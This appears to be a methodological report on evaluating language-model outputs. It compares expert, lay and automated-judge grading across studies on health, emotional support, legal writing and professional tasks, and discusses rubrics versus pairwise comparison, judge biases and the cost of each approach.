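*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) did the most to raise doubts about automated judges in specialist fields. The study recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each expert read 25 prompts from their field, each with one answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5 Turbo. They chose the better answer overall, answered two narrower questions, such as which was more accurate or clearer, and explained their choices. GPT-4 did the same, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to act as an expert. Ten lay users per field also made the overall choice.

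| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Between experts | 75% | 72% |
| Experts and GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Experts and GPT-4 acting as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay users and GPT-4 | 80% | 80% |
| Lay users and GPT-4 acting as an expert | 76% | 76% |

With two options, guessing would give about 50%, so GPT-4 did only slightly better than chance at predicting what experts would choose.

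The written explanations suggest why. Experts looked for errors and possible harm, while GPT-4 often missed such problems and repeated details from the answer instead. One psychologist, for example, objected strongly to an answer that told someone what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 and the experts also judged clarity differently. GPT-4 tended to rate the more detailed answer as clearer, while the experts wanted short answers in simple words. One psychologist noted that too much information might make a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder worry more. GPT-4 and the experts agreed more on tone and on whether an answer should refer people to a professional.

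Szymanski and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 sided with lay users because developers train models mostly on lay people's preferences, but they did not test this. Some of the differences are also tiny. All the GPT-4 rates in the table are multiples of 4%, which suggests that each is based on 25 prompts. If so, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert changed the result for one prompt in each field. The narrower questions had even less data, perhaps ten examples per category.

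### How well do current judges do?

The best recent result comes from *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that tests AI agents on 200 professional tasks, such as turning maps and building records into a report on where a city could install solar panels. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, opens the finished files, looks at the pages and runs code to inspect things like spreadsheet formulas. On 50 tasks, it agreed with experts on 96.2% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.91. The experts agreed with each other on 99.8%.

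Such high agreement is possible because an expert does the difficult thinking when writing the criteria. For each task, an expert spent three to eight hours collecting files, solving the task and writing the rubric, which has 71 criteria on average. Each criterion states the expected value or property, so the judge has little to decide and can grade without the source files. Even so, the judge was not yet as reliable as a second expert. It disagreed with an expert on 3.8% of criteria, while two experts disagreed on 0.2%.

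Grading emotional support takes more judgment. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 answer Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice. They measured three things an answer can do: soothe the person, reframe the situation by offering another way to see it, or endorse the person's own account of what happened and who is to blame. Two raters from a professional counseling program graded 60 answers, and so did two automated judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5.

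The table below shows the results of these and other studies. The row on business cases comes from *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, the study with the automatically generated checklists.

| Task | Measure | Judge and experts | Between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional files (MKA) | Raw agreement | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Medical answers (HealthBench) | Macro-F1 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
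| Business cases | Scores within 10 points | 40% | 46.7% |
| Emotional support: soothing | Weighted kappa | 0.67–0.72 | 0.80 |
| Emotional support: reframing | Weighted kappa | 0.65–0.71 | 0.69 |
| Emotional support: endorsing | Weighted kappa | 0.63–0.65 | 0.40 |

The measures can't be compared across rows, but within each row the judge usually comes close to the experts. As Chi and colleagues explain, judges appear to outperform people in the last row only because the study compared each judge with the average of the two experts. An average is less noisy than one person's rating, so it is easier to agree with.

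GPT-4 had agreed more with lay users than with experts, but these judges agreed more with experts. Their kappa was 0.63 to 0.72 with the experts' average and 0.30 to 0.42 with the lay raters' average. The change could be due to the newer models being more capable, or to their having a detailed rubric, whereas GPT-4 had mostly been asked which answer was better.

### What lay raters miss

Chi and colleagues also had 94 US adults grade answers with a simplified version of the rubric. These lay raters had the most trouble with endorsement. Suppose someone writes that a friend hasn't replied because she doesn't care about them. An answer that comforts the writer without agreeing about the friend can sound just as kind as one that agrees.

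The researchers counted a behavior as present if both experts had marked it, and took the majority vote of about three lay raters per answer:

| Behavior | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% |

Lay raters missed 12 of the 30 endorsements. They also saw soothing in many places where the experts didn't, perhaps because the answers were friendly throughout.

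Lay raters' helpfulness scores did not reveal the problem either. GPT-5.6 endorsed more and reframed less when told to reply as a close friend than when told to reply as a therapist. On a scale from 0 to 4, lay raters scored the friend's answers 2.87 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78, a difference too small to give a developer relying on these ratings a reason to prefer either version.

The sample is small, and the experts often disagreed about endorsement. Endorsement is not always a fault, since some people really have been treated badly. The lay raters were reading about strangers' problems, and someone in distress might judge the answers differently.

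Fluent text can mislead people in other fields too. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, lay people gave uniformly favorable ratings to medical answers from different models, so their ratings hardly separated the models. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators sometimes let factual errors through because they rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness. Written criteria also don't help much if graders replace them with others, as some of these evaluators did when they treated "groundedness", which is about whether sources support a claim, as a question of depth.

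### What experts miss

Experts have blind spots too, though there is less evidence about them. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten researchers tested a system that answers questions about scientific papers. They all compared its answers with the papers, but only one set out to check the citations. The others found wrong citations only by chance. A criterion about citations would have fixed this, and an automated judge with access to the papers could probably have applied it.

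Experts also can't easily tell what a lay reader will understand. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, the ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. The physicians were rating other qualities, so they may have noticed this, but an evaluation that used only their ratings would favor answers that patients struggle with. The dietitians and psychologists in the 2024 study cared about simple language, so experts can consider the reader if asked. The most direct way to find out whether they judge a reader's understanding correctly is to ask lay users.

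This suggests giving lay raters criteria about their own experience, such as "I know what to do next", rather than asking them whether the advice is right.

### When experts disagree

When experts disagree, the HealthBench data suggest looking at the question and the criterion before assuming carelessness or letting a majority decide. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases they graded. Borgohain and Mariathas estimated that 2.4% of the variation in verdicts came from which physician was grading and 15.8% from which criterion they applied. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or from physicians being inconsistent.

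So the problem is not mainly that some doctors are strict and others lenient. When the researchers ignored the votes of seven unusual graders, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. What was missing from the conversation mattered more:

| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

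Surprisingly, genuine medical uncertainty made no difference to physicians' disagreement. Perhaps physicians who don't know the right treatment can still agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty. When the user hasn't given their age or symptoms, each physician may imagine a different patient. However, these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain even if the conversations were better written.

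Averaging is a good response when experts are measuring the same thing with some random error. If r is the reliability of one rater, the average of k raters has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the study of emotional support, one lay rater's reliability was 0.29 for soothing and 0.08 for endorsing. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching 0.70 would take the average of 6 raters for soothing and 27 for endorsing. Averaging removes only random error. If most lay raters mistake agreement for kindness, adding raters will make the average reflect that mistake more consistently.

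Sometimes both experts have good reasons, as the two math teachers who disagreed about the discriminant may have had. An average of their verdicts would represent neither view, so it is better to accept either kind of answer or to report how many experts would pass it. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping all the verdicts, so that evaluators can tell a wrong answer from one that follows a minority view. Making that distinction takes at least three graders, and 94% of the HealthBench cases had only two.

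If the experts understood the criterion differently, the evaluator should rewrite it. Graders for *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of riddles from different cultures, agreed on the scores but much less on the type of error. Kappa for the 13 error types was only 0.31 to 0.41, depending on how the researchers counted near misses. The researchers mostly blame their guidelines, which didn't make clear, for example, when an answer deserved partial credit.

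For the cereal question, two dietitians might disagree about whether a response "Handles allergies appropriately" but agree about whether it "Asks about nut allergies before recommending a cereal with nuts". The new wording also accounts for the missing information without adding it to the prompt, which keeps the test realistic because real users leave things out.

To find out which case applies, an evaluator can ask the experts to explain their verdicts and regrade a few outputs. An expert who reverses their own verdict is probably inconsistent. Nobody did this for HealthBench, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate inconsistency from real differences of opinion.

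### Known biases of automated judges

A judge that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other can still be worse than another expert, because its errors may all go in the same direction. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian test of how well models remember what users have told them, compared two judges with similar error rates. POLLUX made mistakes on 5.0% of the questions and DeepSeek-R1 on 6.2%. Of the mistakes that affected whether an answer passed, 64% of POLLUX's were too strict, while 77% of DeepSeek-R1's were too lenient.

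Evaluators can deliberately choose a strict judge. Zheng and colleagues had two judges for their Chinese medical cases, GPT-5.1 and a small model trained on physicians' verdicts. They used GPT-5.1 for the main scores partly because it passed fewer criteria, which makes the results more conservative.

Judges are also more likely to reject correct answers that differ from the expected one. On CulturalRiddles, they rejected 25% to 29% of valid alternative answers, but only about 5% of the answers that people had labeled simply correct. This could be a bigger problem for a checklist based on one expert's solution, because a request for dietary advice has a much wider range of good answers than a riddle. Adding acceptable alternatives to the criterion should help.

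Longer answers often score higher. On HealthBench Professional, a setting that made GPT-5.4 write about 1,300 more characters raised its score by 3.9 points. OpenMFM reports that the benchmark subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which cancels nearly all of that gain. A judge's preference for length isn't the only possible cause, because a longer answer may contain more of what the rubric requires. A length penalty lowers the score for useful detail as well as padding, so a criterion against unnecessary detail may be fairer where the reader needs a short answer.

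Models may also favor outputs from their own family, as Pombal and colleagues found even for objective criteria. Singh and colleagues chose an OpenAI judge partly to avoid favoring Google's Gemini. They saw no sign that the judge favored OpenAI's models, since GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models they tested. This is weak evidence, because a model can receive extra points and still come last. Grading the same outputs with a judge from a third company would be a better test.

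A judge comparing two outputs may favor one because it comes first or second, so the 2024 study randomized the order. Showing the judge each pair in both orders also reveals how often the order changes its choice. Judges that grade one output at a time don't have this problem.

Using several judges helps less than it seems to, because they often make the same mistakes. The judges in CulturalRiddles shared about two-thirds of their errors. In the emotional support study, the two judges agreed with each other (kappa 0.75 to 0.78) more than either agreed with the experts. People also disagreed more often about the CulturalRiddles answers that divided the judges, so those answers are good candidates for human review. But reviewing only those would miss every error the judges share, so people should also check some verdicts the judges agree on.

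## Should experts score against criteria or compare outputs?

In the first study to try both methods with the same pool of professionals, lawyers ranked outputs far better by comparing them than by scoring them against criteria, and comparing took less than half as long. Part of this advantage may come from a preference for longer answers, though, and a comparison doesn't show what is wrong with the losing output. Comparing therefore suits evaluators who need a ranking, but criteria are more useful for fixing a product or justifying a grade.

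A rubric only works if someone can put into words what makes an output good. An experienced lawyer may see at once that one memo is more persuasive than another but be unable to write a yes/no criterion for persuasiveness that a colleague could apply. Comparative judgment avoids this problem because the expert only has to choose the better of two outputs.

### How choices become a ranking

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone set out the theory in 1927. He wanted to measure things that have no physical unit, such as how strongly a statement opposes capital punishment, and he observed that people compare two things more reliably than they score either one alone. Education researchers later applied the idea to essays. Teachers repeatedly choose the better of two essays, and a program turns their choices into a scale. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which this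 method made essay marking more reliable, and one in which novices did about as well as experienced raters.

The usual way to turn choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every output a strength:

probability that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

Suppose dietitians comparing answers to the cereal question prefer answer A to answer B two-thirds of the time, and B to C three-quarters of the time. Strengths of 6 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C fit these results, since 6/(6 + 3) = 67% and 3/(3 + 1) = 75%. The model then predicts that A would beat C in 6/(6 + 1) = 86% of comparisons, even if nobody has compared them. Real choices rarely fit this neatly, so a program looks for the strengths that make the observed choices most likely.

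The model's predictions depend only on the ratios between strengths, so strengths of 12, 6 and 2 would give the same predictions as 6, 3 and 1. The strengths therefore can't show whether any of the answers is good. Even if all three answers called a sugary cereal healthy, one would still rank first.

### The JudgmentBench experiment

Yang and colleagues used 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private test that the legal AI company Harvey compiled in 2024. One task is to revise an indemnification clause (a promise to cover another party's losses) in a client's favor, and another is to prepare questions for a first interview with a defendant. Each task came with a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria written by legal experts.

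To compare the two methods fairly, the researchers needed a standard of quality that came from neither, so they told Claude Opus 4.6 to write at one of three levels: excellent, good or intermediate. The level applied to six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions for each task at each level so that one unusually good answer could not decide the result.

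The 51 practicing lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience, alternated between the methods. On one task, a lawyer scored three outputs, one from each level, against the rubric. On the next, the lawyer saw three outputs in pairs and chose the better of each pair, with no ties allowed. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

| Measure | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
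| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Single judgments that match the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

For the rank correlation, the researchers combined all the lawyers' judgments on a task into one order of the three levels, using average scores for the rubrics and Bradley–Terry strengths for the comparisons. The correlation is 1 if the order is as intended, 0.5 if two neighboring levels are swapped, and −1 if it is reversed. An average of 0.908 is about what would result from one such swap in five or six of the 30 tasks. Random orders would average 0, so the rubrics did little better than chance.

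The second measure looks at one judgment at a time, and guessing would score 50%. The gap between the methods is smaller here, at 12.7 percentage points, because combining many judgments amplifies a weak but consistent preference. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer independently has a 66.9% chance of choosing the higher level, the majority will be right about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if each has a 54.2% chance. Adding graders also can't fix a rubric that measures the wrong thing, because averaging removes only random error.

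The relevant measure depends on the decision. A company that ranks models using hundreds of choices can expect something like the first result. A law firm that asks one lawyer to pick the better of two drafts should expect something like the second, where a lawyer's choice went against the intended order a third of the time.

### Did the lawyers just prefer longer answers?

The excellent outputs were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones, and in 99.3% of comparisons the longer output came from the higher level. Length affected the lawyers' choices, but they can't have picked the longer text every time, because they would then have matched the intended order almost perfectly.

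Yang and colleagues tested this by asking 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. They left the excellent output in each pair unchanged and had the model rewrite the weaker one. The weaker output had been shorter than the excellent one, and the rewrite made it longer by about the same amount. The lawyers had originally chosen the excellent output in 70.3% of these pairs, but chose it in only 43.7% after the change.

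The researchers estimate the effect of length by assuming that being longer helps an output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it:

before: 50% + other differences + length = 70.3%

after: 50% + other differences − length = 43.7%

Solving these gives 13.3 percentage points for length and 7.0 for everything else, so about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. If the outputs had been equally long, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent one about 57% of the time, slightly more than the 54.2% for rubric scores.

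That comparison is rough because the lawyers did not score the rewritten outputs against the rubrics, and rubric scores may also depend on length. A longer legal analysis can be better because it covers more exceptions, and some of the rewritten outputs may have improved. Still, the test shows that the 0.908 can't be taken as a measure of how well lawyers recognize legal quality.

The time saving needs similar caution. Part of it is real, because the three pairs contain only three different outputs, so the lawyer sees each one twice. But two minutes is not long enough to read two legal documents closely, and a lawyer in a hurry is more likely to judge them by length.

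### Were the quality levels and rubrics fair?

The intended order is only what the prompt asked for. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience found the differences realistic, and GPT-5.4 preferred excellent outputs to good ones in 69 of 100 pairs and good ones to intermediate ones in 67. But GPT-5.4 checked the order by comparing outputs, so it could only confirm differences that show up in comparisons. This may have favored the comparison method.

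All six qualities also rose and fell together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but unclear. When the researchers mixed the levels within an output, GPT-5.4's comparisons still matched the intended order more often than its rubric scores did (58% against 45%), but no lawyers graded these outputs.

The rubrics are a bigger problem because Harvey's experts wrote them for its own test, not to separate these three levels. In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of the 84 criteria matched one of the six qualities, and most of those matched completeness. When Yang and colleagues compared outputs from different levels on a single criterion, the two outputs received the same points about three-quarters of the time. A criterion that scores both outputs the same doesn't help rank them, though it may still be worth keeping as a safeguard.

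Human rubrics worked much better in RubricBench, where the researchers had first tested some of them on sample outputs. So JudgmentBench is better evidence against reusing an existing rubric for a new purpose than against written criteria in general. Its outputs are public, so other researchers could test this by writing new rubrics for them.

The results also give little support to the idea that comparisons capture expertise that nobody can put into words. If they did, the most experienced lawyers should have gained the most from comparing, but they gained the least:

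| Experience | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 4–7 years | 55.5% | 74.3% |
| 8–11 years | 55.5% | 67.5% |
| 20 years or more | 50.6% | 55.7% |

A simpler explanation is that comparing is easier than scoring, which would help less experienced lawyers as well. The senior lawyers may also have had a different idea of quality from the one in the prompt. For example, they may have preferred a short memo. The groups were small, and individual lawyers varied a lot.

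### Automated judges

All eight automated judges in the study matched the intended order more often when comparing outputs than when scoring them against rubrics. GPT-5.4 rose from 42.7% to 59.9%, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 46.5% to 89.0%. Claude's higher result may not mean it judged better than the lawyers, who reached 66.9%, because a Claude model wrote the outputs and always choosing the longer one would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time.

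GPT-5.4's rubric scores were worse than guessing because of penalties. It gave the excellent outputs more points for meeting criteria, but it also deducted more from them for faults such as irrelevant material, probably because longer texts contain more to object to. Its average scores put 37% of the pairs of levels in the right order. Removing the penalties raised this to 71%, the same as when GPT-5.4 compared outputs instead of scoring them. Removing penalties from the lawyers' scores made little difference.

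### What criteria offer that comparisons don't

An evaluator can use a rubric to score a single new output. With comparative judgment, someone has to compare each new output with others. A score against fixed criteria can also show whether an output is good enough to use, which its place in a ranking can't.

Criteria also show what went wrong. If a memo fails the criterion "States the filing deadline," the developer knows what to fix. A comparison shows only which memo the expert preferred, unless the expert explains the choice.

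The third advantage is that other people can check the grade. Nagl (2026) argues in *SoK*, a review of how to grade legal writing, that rubrics should remain the default even though comparisons ordered the outputs better in JudgmentBench. A rubric lets others check the standard, how the grader applied it to each answer, and the final decision. Nagl rates pairwise comparison as failing on reasons, feedback and the examiner's control over the grade. In Germany, for instance, law candidates have a right to the essential reasons for their grade, and being told that another candidate's answer was better would hardly count as a reason.

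A grade can be wrong even if it can be checked. German examiners must not mark a defensible solution as wrong just because it differs from the expected one, and Nagl found no study that had tested whether automated graders of legal answers follow this rule. A grader using a rubric based on one solution could break the rule consistently, even with every step documented.

### GDPval: comparisons on a large scale

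OpenAI chose expert comparisons as the main measure for *GDPval*, its test of professional work. The full test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as nursing, accounting and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

For the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published, experts in the relevant occupation received the request and unlabeled work by models and by a human professional. They ranked the work and explained their choices in writing. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying against the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. A 2026 poster on *GDPval* reports roughly 74% for the top model.

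Each comparison took over an hour on average, so comparing isn't always quick. Comparisons in JudgmentBench took two minutes because the outputs were shorter and the instructions discouraged lawyers from spending long on any one evaluation.

*GDPval* also shows that a win rate reveals little about how serious mistakes are. To find out how bad GPT-5's losses were, the researchers had to ask other experts to grade the losing work again. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic," including roughly 3% for work that would be harmful or dangerously wrong. In 23% of cases, the second expert preferred GPT-5's work.

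OpenAI built an automated grader as a cheaper alternative to expert grading. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Its agreement with the experts was lower on work by OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because the grader is based on GPT-5 and may favor similar work. It can't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access. OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for experts.

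Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a later version of the test in which a panel of automated judges makes all the comparisons. It reports the results as Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry strengths on a different scale. Comparisons determine only the differences between ratings, so it fixes one model's rating at 1600.

### Combining comparisons and criteria

A judge can use a rubric to compare two outputs. The automated grader for *GDPval* receives the request, the source files, both pieces of work and a rubric, then picks the better piece. The judge in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, receives the same information. In that study, three different judges gave the same verdict in 72% to 77% of comparisons.

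The best evidence for using rubrics to guide comparisons comes from RubricBench, where human rubrics greatly improved automated judges' choices. The same may not hold for experts, who already have their own standards. Yang and colleagues also suggest this design, but the lawyers in their study used rubrics and comparisons separately.

The opposite order is to compare first and derive the criteria from the experts' reasons:

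1. Experts choose between pairs of outputs and write down why.
2. Someone groups the reasons and turns the recurring ones into criteria.
3. The experts compare new pairs, a grader scores the same outputs with the criteria, and the evaluator examines every pair where the two disagree.

*GDPval* did something close to the first two steps. It grouped the experts' explanations into types of failure and found that models often lost because they ignored reference data or delivered the wrong kind of file. A criterion such as "Delivers the report as a PDF, as requested" follows directly from the second type of failure.

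The third step matters because people don't always know why they chose something. A lawyer who was swayed by length may sincerely write that the longer memo was "more thorough," and a criterion based on this would build the bias into the rubric. The bias is easier to detect if the new pairs include some of similar length, or some in which the weaker output is longer. The new pairs should also include outputs from a different model to guard against overfitting.

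## What does each source cost in time and money?

Expert time is by far the largest cost. A model can write a rubric for about two cents, and an automated judge can apply a long one for less than a dollar, while an expert may need minutes or hours to do either. Paying an expert to write a rubric for a judge therefore saves money only if the judge grades enough outputs with it. In a simple example, the rubric breaks even at five or six outputs per prompt, but some published rubrics took so long to write that they would need many more.

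### A simple cost model

The evaluator pays for writing a rubric once per prompt and for grading once per output. For one prompt with n outputs, the costs are:

direct expert grading = n × e

expert rubric with an automated judge = w + n × j

Here w is the cost of writing the rubric, e is what an expert costs per graded output, and j is what the judge costs per output. The two totals are equal when

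n = w / (e − j)

The experts and lay users in the study by Szymanski and colleagues typically spent 25 minutes per scenario on criteria. The lawyers in JudgmentBench took a median of 4.73 minutes to score an output. A model judge takes almost no human time, so using a rubric takes less human time than scoring by hand once a scenario has at least six outputs (25 / 4.73 ≈ 5.3).

This comparison is only an illustration, because dietitians and math teachers wrote criteria, while lawyers graded outputs against rubrics that someone else had already written. If experts need a rubric to grade anyway, the cost of writing it is the same whether experts or a model judge do the grading, and the judge is cheaper from the first output.

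The table below converts the example into dollars. It uses two figures from Shah and colleagues' study of clinical notes: $100 an hour for experts and 2 cents for a generated rubric. The judge costs 27 cents per output, as in *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI agents that write research reports.

| Who does what | 1 output | 5 outputs | 20 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grades without a rubric | $8.33 | $41.67 | $166.67 |
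| Expert writes the rubric and grades | $50.00 | $83.33 | $208.33 |
| Expert writes, judge grades | $41.94 | $43.02 | $47.07 |
| Model writes, expert grades | $8.35 | $41.69 | $166.69 |
| Model writes, judge grades | $0.29 | $1.37 | $5.42 |

Shah and colleagues consider the fourth arrangement inefficient because it uses expensive expert time on grading, which they see as the less valuable job. The last arrangement is by far the cheapest, but it has all the weaknesses of generated rubrics and involves no expert who could notice them.

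The experts' hourly rate barely affects the break-even point, since it raises the cost of writing and grading equally. Setup costs matter more. If using a judge adds a setup cost s, such as having experts check its grades, and the evaluation has P prompts, the formula becomes

n = (w + s/P) / (e − j)

Suppose experts spend 500 minutes grading 100 outputs to check the judge. With 50 prompts, this check adds 10 minutes per prompt and raises the break-even point from 5 outputs to 7. With only 10 prompts, the check adds 50 minutes per prompt and raises the break-even point to 15 outputs.

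### What experts' rubrics have cost

Shah and colleagues kept the most detailed records. Their 20 clinicians worked 919 hours over five months. For each case, a clinician compared three to five notes, picked the best and worst, and wrote a rubric. An automated judge then used the rubric to score both notes three times. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score. Only about half of the 5,797 rubrics passed.

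The study reports a cost of 17.7 minutes, or about $29.50, per accepted rubric, but it used only 1,646 of those rubrics. Dividing the 919 hours by that number gives 33 minutes and $56 per rubric used.

The rubrics still saved time, because the judge could apply them to 70 notes per case, ten from each of seven versions of the system. If a clinician needed five minutes per note, grading all 57,610 notes once would have taken about 4,800 hours.

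Longer tasks need far more time per rubric. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had 38 professionals in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting create 80 tasks that call for reports of several pages. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 101 questions for AI research agents, with 2,593 criteria. One person wrote each question and its criteria, a second gave feedback until both were satisfied, and a third did a final review.

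| Material | Human time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 18 minutes per accepted rubric | Comparing notes, writing the rubric and reviewing its scores |
| Professional reports | 10–20 hours per task | Writing the task and 15–60 criteria, then grading three outputs |
| Research questions | About 28 hours per question | All human work on the benchmark |

These figures are not directly comparable, because the last two include much more than writing criteria. At most, all 28 hours went into the rubric. In that case, the break-even point is 28 outputs if an expert needs an hour to grade a research report, or 336 if five minutes is enough.

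There is less information about pay. Wang and colleagues report that their annotators often earned more per hour than full-time employees in the same professions. Yang and colleagues valued the 242 hours that lawyers spent on JudgmentBench at about $48,500, using $1,000 an hour for lawyers at partner law firms and $125 for those recruited through a data company. These are estimates of what the time was worth, and many of the lawyers worked for free. At those rates, five minutes of grading is worth either $83 or $10, so a budget depends heavily on where the lawyers are recruited.

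Recruitment and quality control also cost time and money. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a test of expert-level tasks, candidates had to pass an exam in their field and a trial task. Such screening takes staff time even for candidates who never write a criterion. In *ProfBench*, reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement, even though their writers had already passed tests. Evaluators should therefore budget for a second expert to review the criteria and for rewriting.

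### Do model-written drafts save expert time?

Drafting rubrics with a model probably saves time, but it isn't clear how much. Tkachenko and colleagues call the savings from editing generated rubrics "enormous" without giving a figure. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents that edit PowerPoint files, two models drafted the rubrics, but six experts still spent about 150 hours revising them and checking each other's revisions. The team then tried the rubrics on sample solutions of varying quality and found more problems to fix.

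In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a senior auditor first wrote example rubrics for the core areas of an audit. A model then extended them to the other tasks, and licensed accountants revised the results after trying them on several models' outputs. Auditors spent just over 1,100 hours on the project, including the time spent creating and solving the tasks. This total doesn't show how much time the model's drafts saved, because measuring that would require a comparison with experts who wrote similar rubrics from scratch.

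In the cost model, a draft that cut writing time from 25 minutes to 15 would lower the break-even point from five outputs to three, but it might also reduce quality. Sharma and colleagues did not allow generated criteria because they worried that people who only review a model's list would anchor on it.

Model-written rubrics cost almost nothing without expert editing. OpenAI's o3 wrote Shah and colleagues' 823 generated rubrics for about $14, which makes a clinician's rubric well over a thousand times as expensive. However, only the clinicians' rubrics had to pass the test with the best and worst notes. If half of the model's rubrics had failed that test, each usable one would have cost less than four cents, which is still far below the cost of having an expert review it.

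A generated rubric can also depend on material that costs more than the rubric itself. In *RubiCap* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, it cost $110.75 to have Gemini 2.5 Pro write rubrics for 50,000 images. Generating the example descriptions the method needed cost another $517.44.

### Are models 720 times faster than experts?

When discussing how models could reduce the cost of human evaluation, Szymanski and colleagues cite a finding that a model worked about 720 times as fast as human experts. The figure comes from *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering* (Hymel and Johnson, 2025), which compared GPT-4 with freelancers. Their task was to write requirements for new software, mostly lists of features, not to grade anything.

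The study didn't measure how long the freelancers needed, either. Hymel and Johnson asked each of them for as many features as possible in one hour. They don't explain how they arrived at 720, but an hour is 720 times as long as five seconds. If they had given the freelancers half an hour, the same calculation would have produced 360. They acknowledge that they treated one prompt as equal to an hour of human work to stay within their budget.

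The study offers some evidence that models can draft requirements cheaply. GPT-4's lists cost about 6 cents each, compared with $100 for a freelancer's, and the clients who had proposed the software rated how well each list matched their idea about 1.1 points higher for GPT-4 on a ten-point scale. But the freelancers couldn't ask the clients questions, which removed one of the main advantages of hiring a person. A list of requirements resembles a rubric, so the result is more relevant to writing criteria than to grading.

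### Why lay criteria can be cheap

Lay criteria cost little if a company is already planning a usability test of its chatbot, in which the team watches ordinary users try it out by reading its outputs. The company has to recruit the users and run the sessions anyway, so the only extra work is asking them what a good answer should contain and turning their replies into criteria.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend this approach and expect the added cost to be low, though they haven't tested it. Each scenario took about 15 minutes in their study. At that rate, five users would need less than four hours in total to add criteria for three scenarios each, and in a usability test they would spend part of that time reading outputs anyway. Lay users' requests for plain language or clear headings also tend to apply to many prompts, so the company doesn't have to collect them again for each one.

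Without a planned test, the company has to find users itself. Hymel and Johnson first looked for unpaid participants on LinkedIn, but too few took part, so they paid people through the freelance site Upwork instead.

### What falling model prices change

The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen an estimated 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could correctly answer 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

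The exact rate of price decline is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Roodman and Bye also find that the decline slows with time, from 66% per quarter when a model first reaches a score to 32% two years later. Their benchmarks cover math, science and games, so the price of judging dietary advice at a given level of quality may fall at a different rate.

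Cheaper judges hardly change the break-even point, because judges already cost little. In the dollar example, the break-even point is 5.2 outputs with a 27-cent judge and would be 5 with a free one. Cheaper judges have a larger effect on how the evaluator divides the budget, since experts' hours don't get cheaper in the same way.

*DRBench Pro* shows how checking a judge can cost far more than running it. The judge graded 2,304 reports for $629. To check it, ten annotators with PhD-level training labeled 3,695 criteria from 12 of the reports. Two people labeled each criterion separately, and a third settled disagreements. If each of the 7,390 initial labels took one minute at $50 an hour (an invented rate), checking the judge would have cost about $6,200, or 91% of the combined bill. If the judge's price fell 13-fold, the bill would drop only from about $6,800 to $6,200, and checking would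 account for 99% of it.

Switching to a cheaper judge can cost more than it saves, because people need to check the new one. Grading about half of *ProfBench* cost $41.46 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and $0.50 with the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The cheaper judge scored only 1.5 points lower on a measure that rewards agreement with experts and penalizes favoring particular models. But at $100 an hour, the $41 saved on one run would pay for less than half an hour of checking, so the switch makes sense only for an evaluator who plans to run the judge many times.

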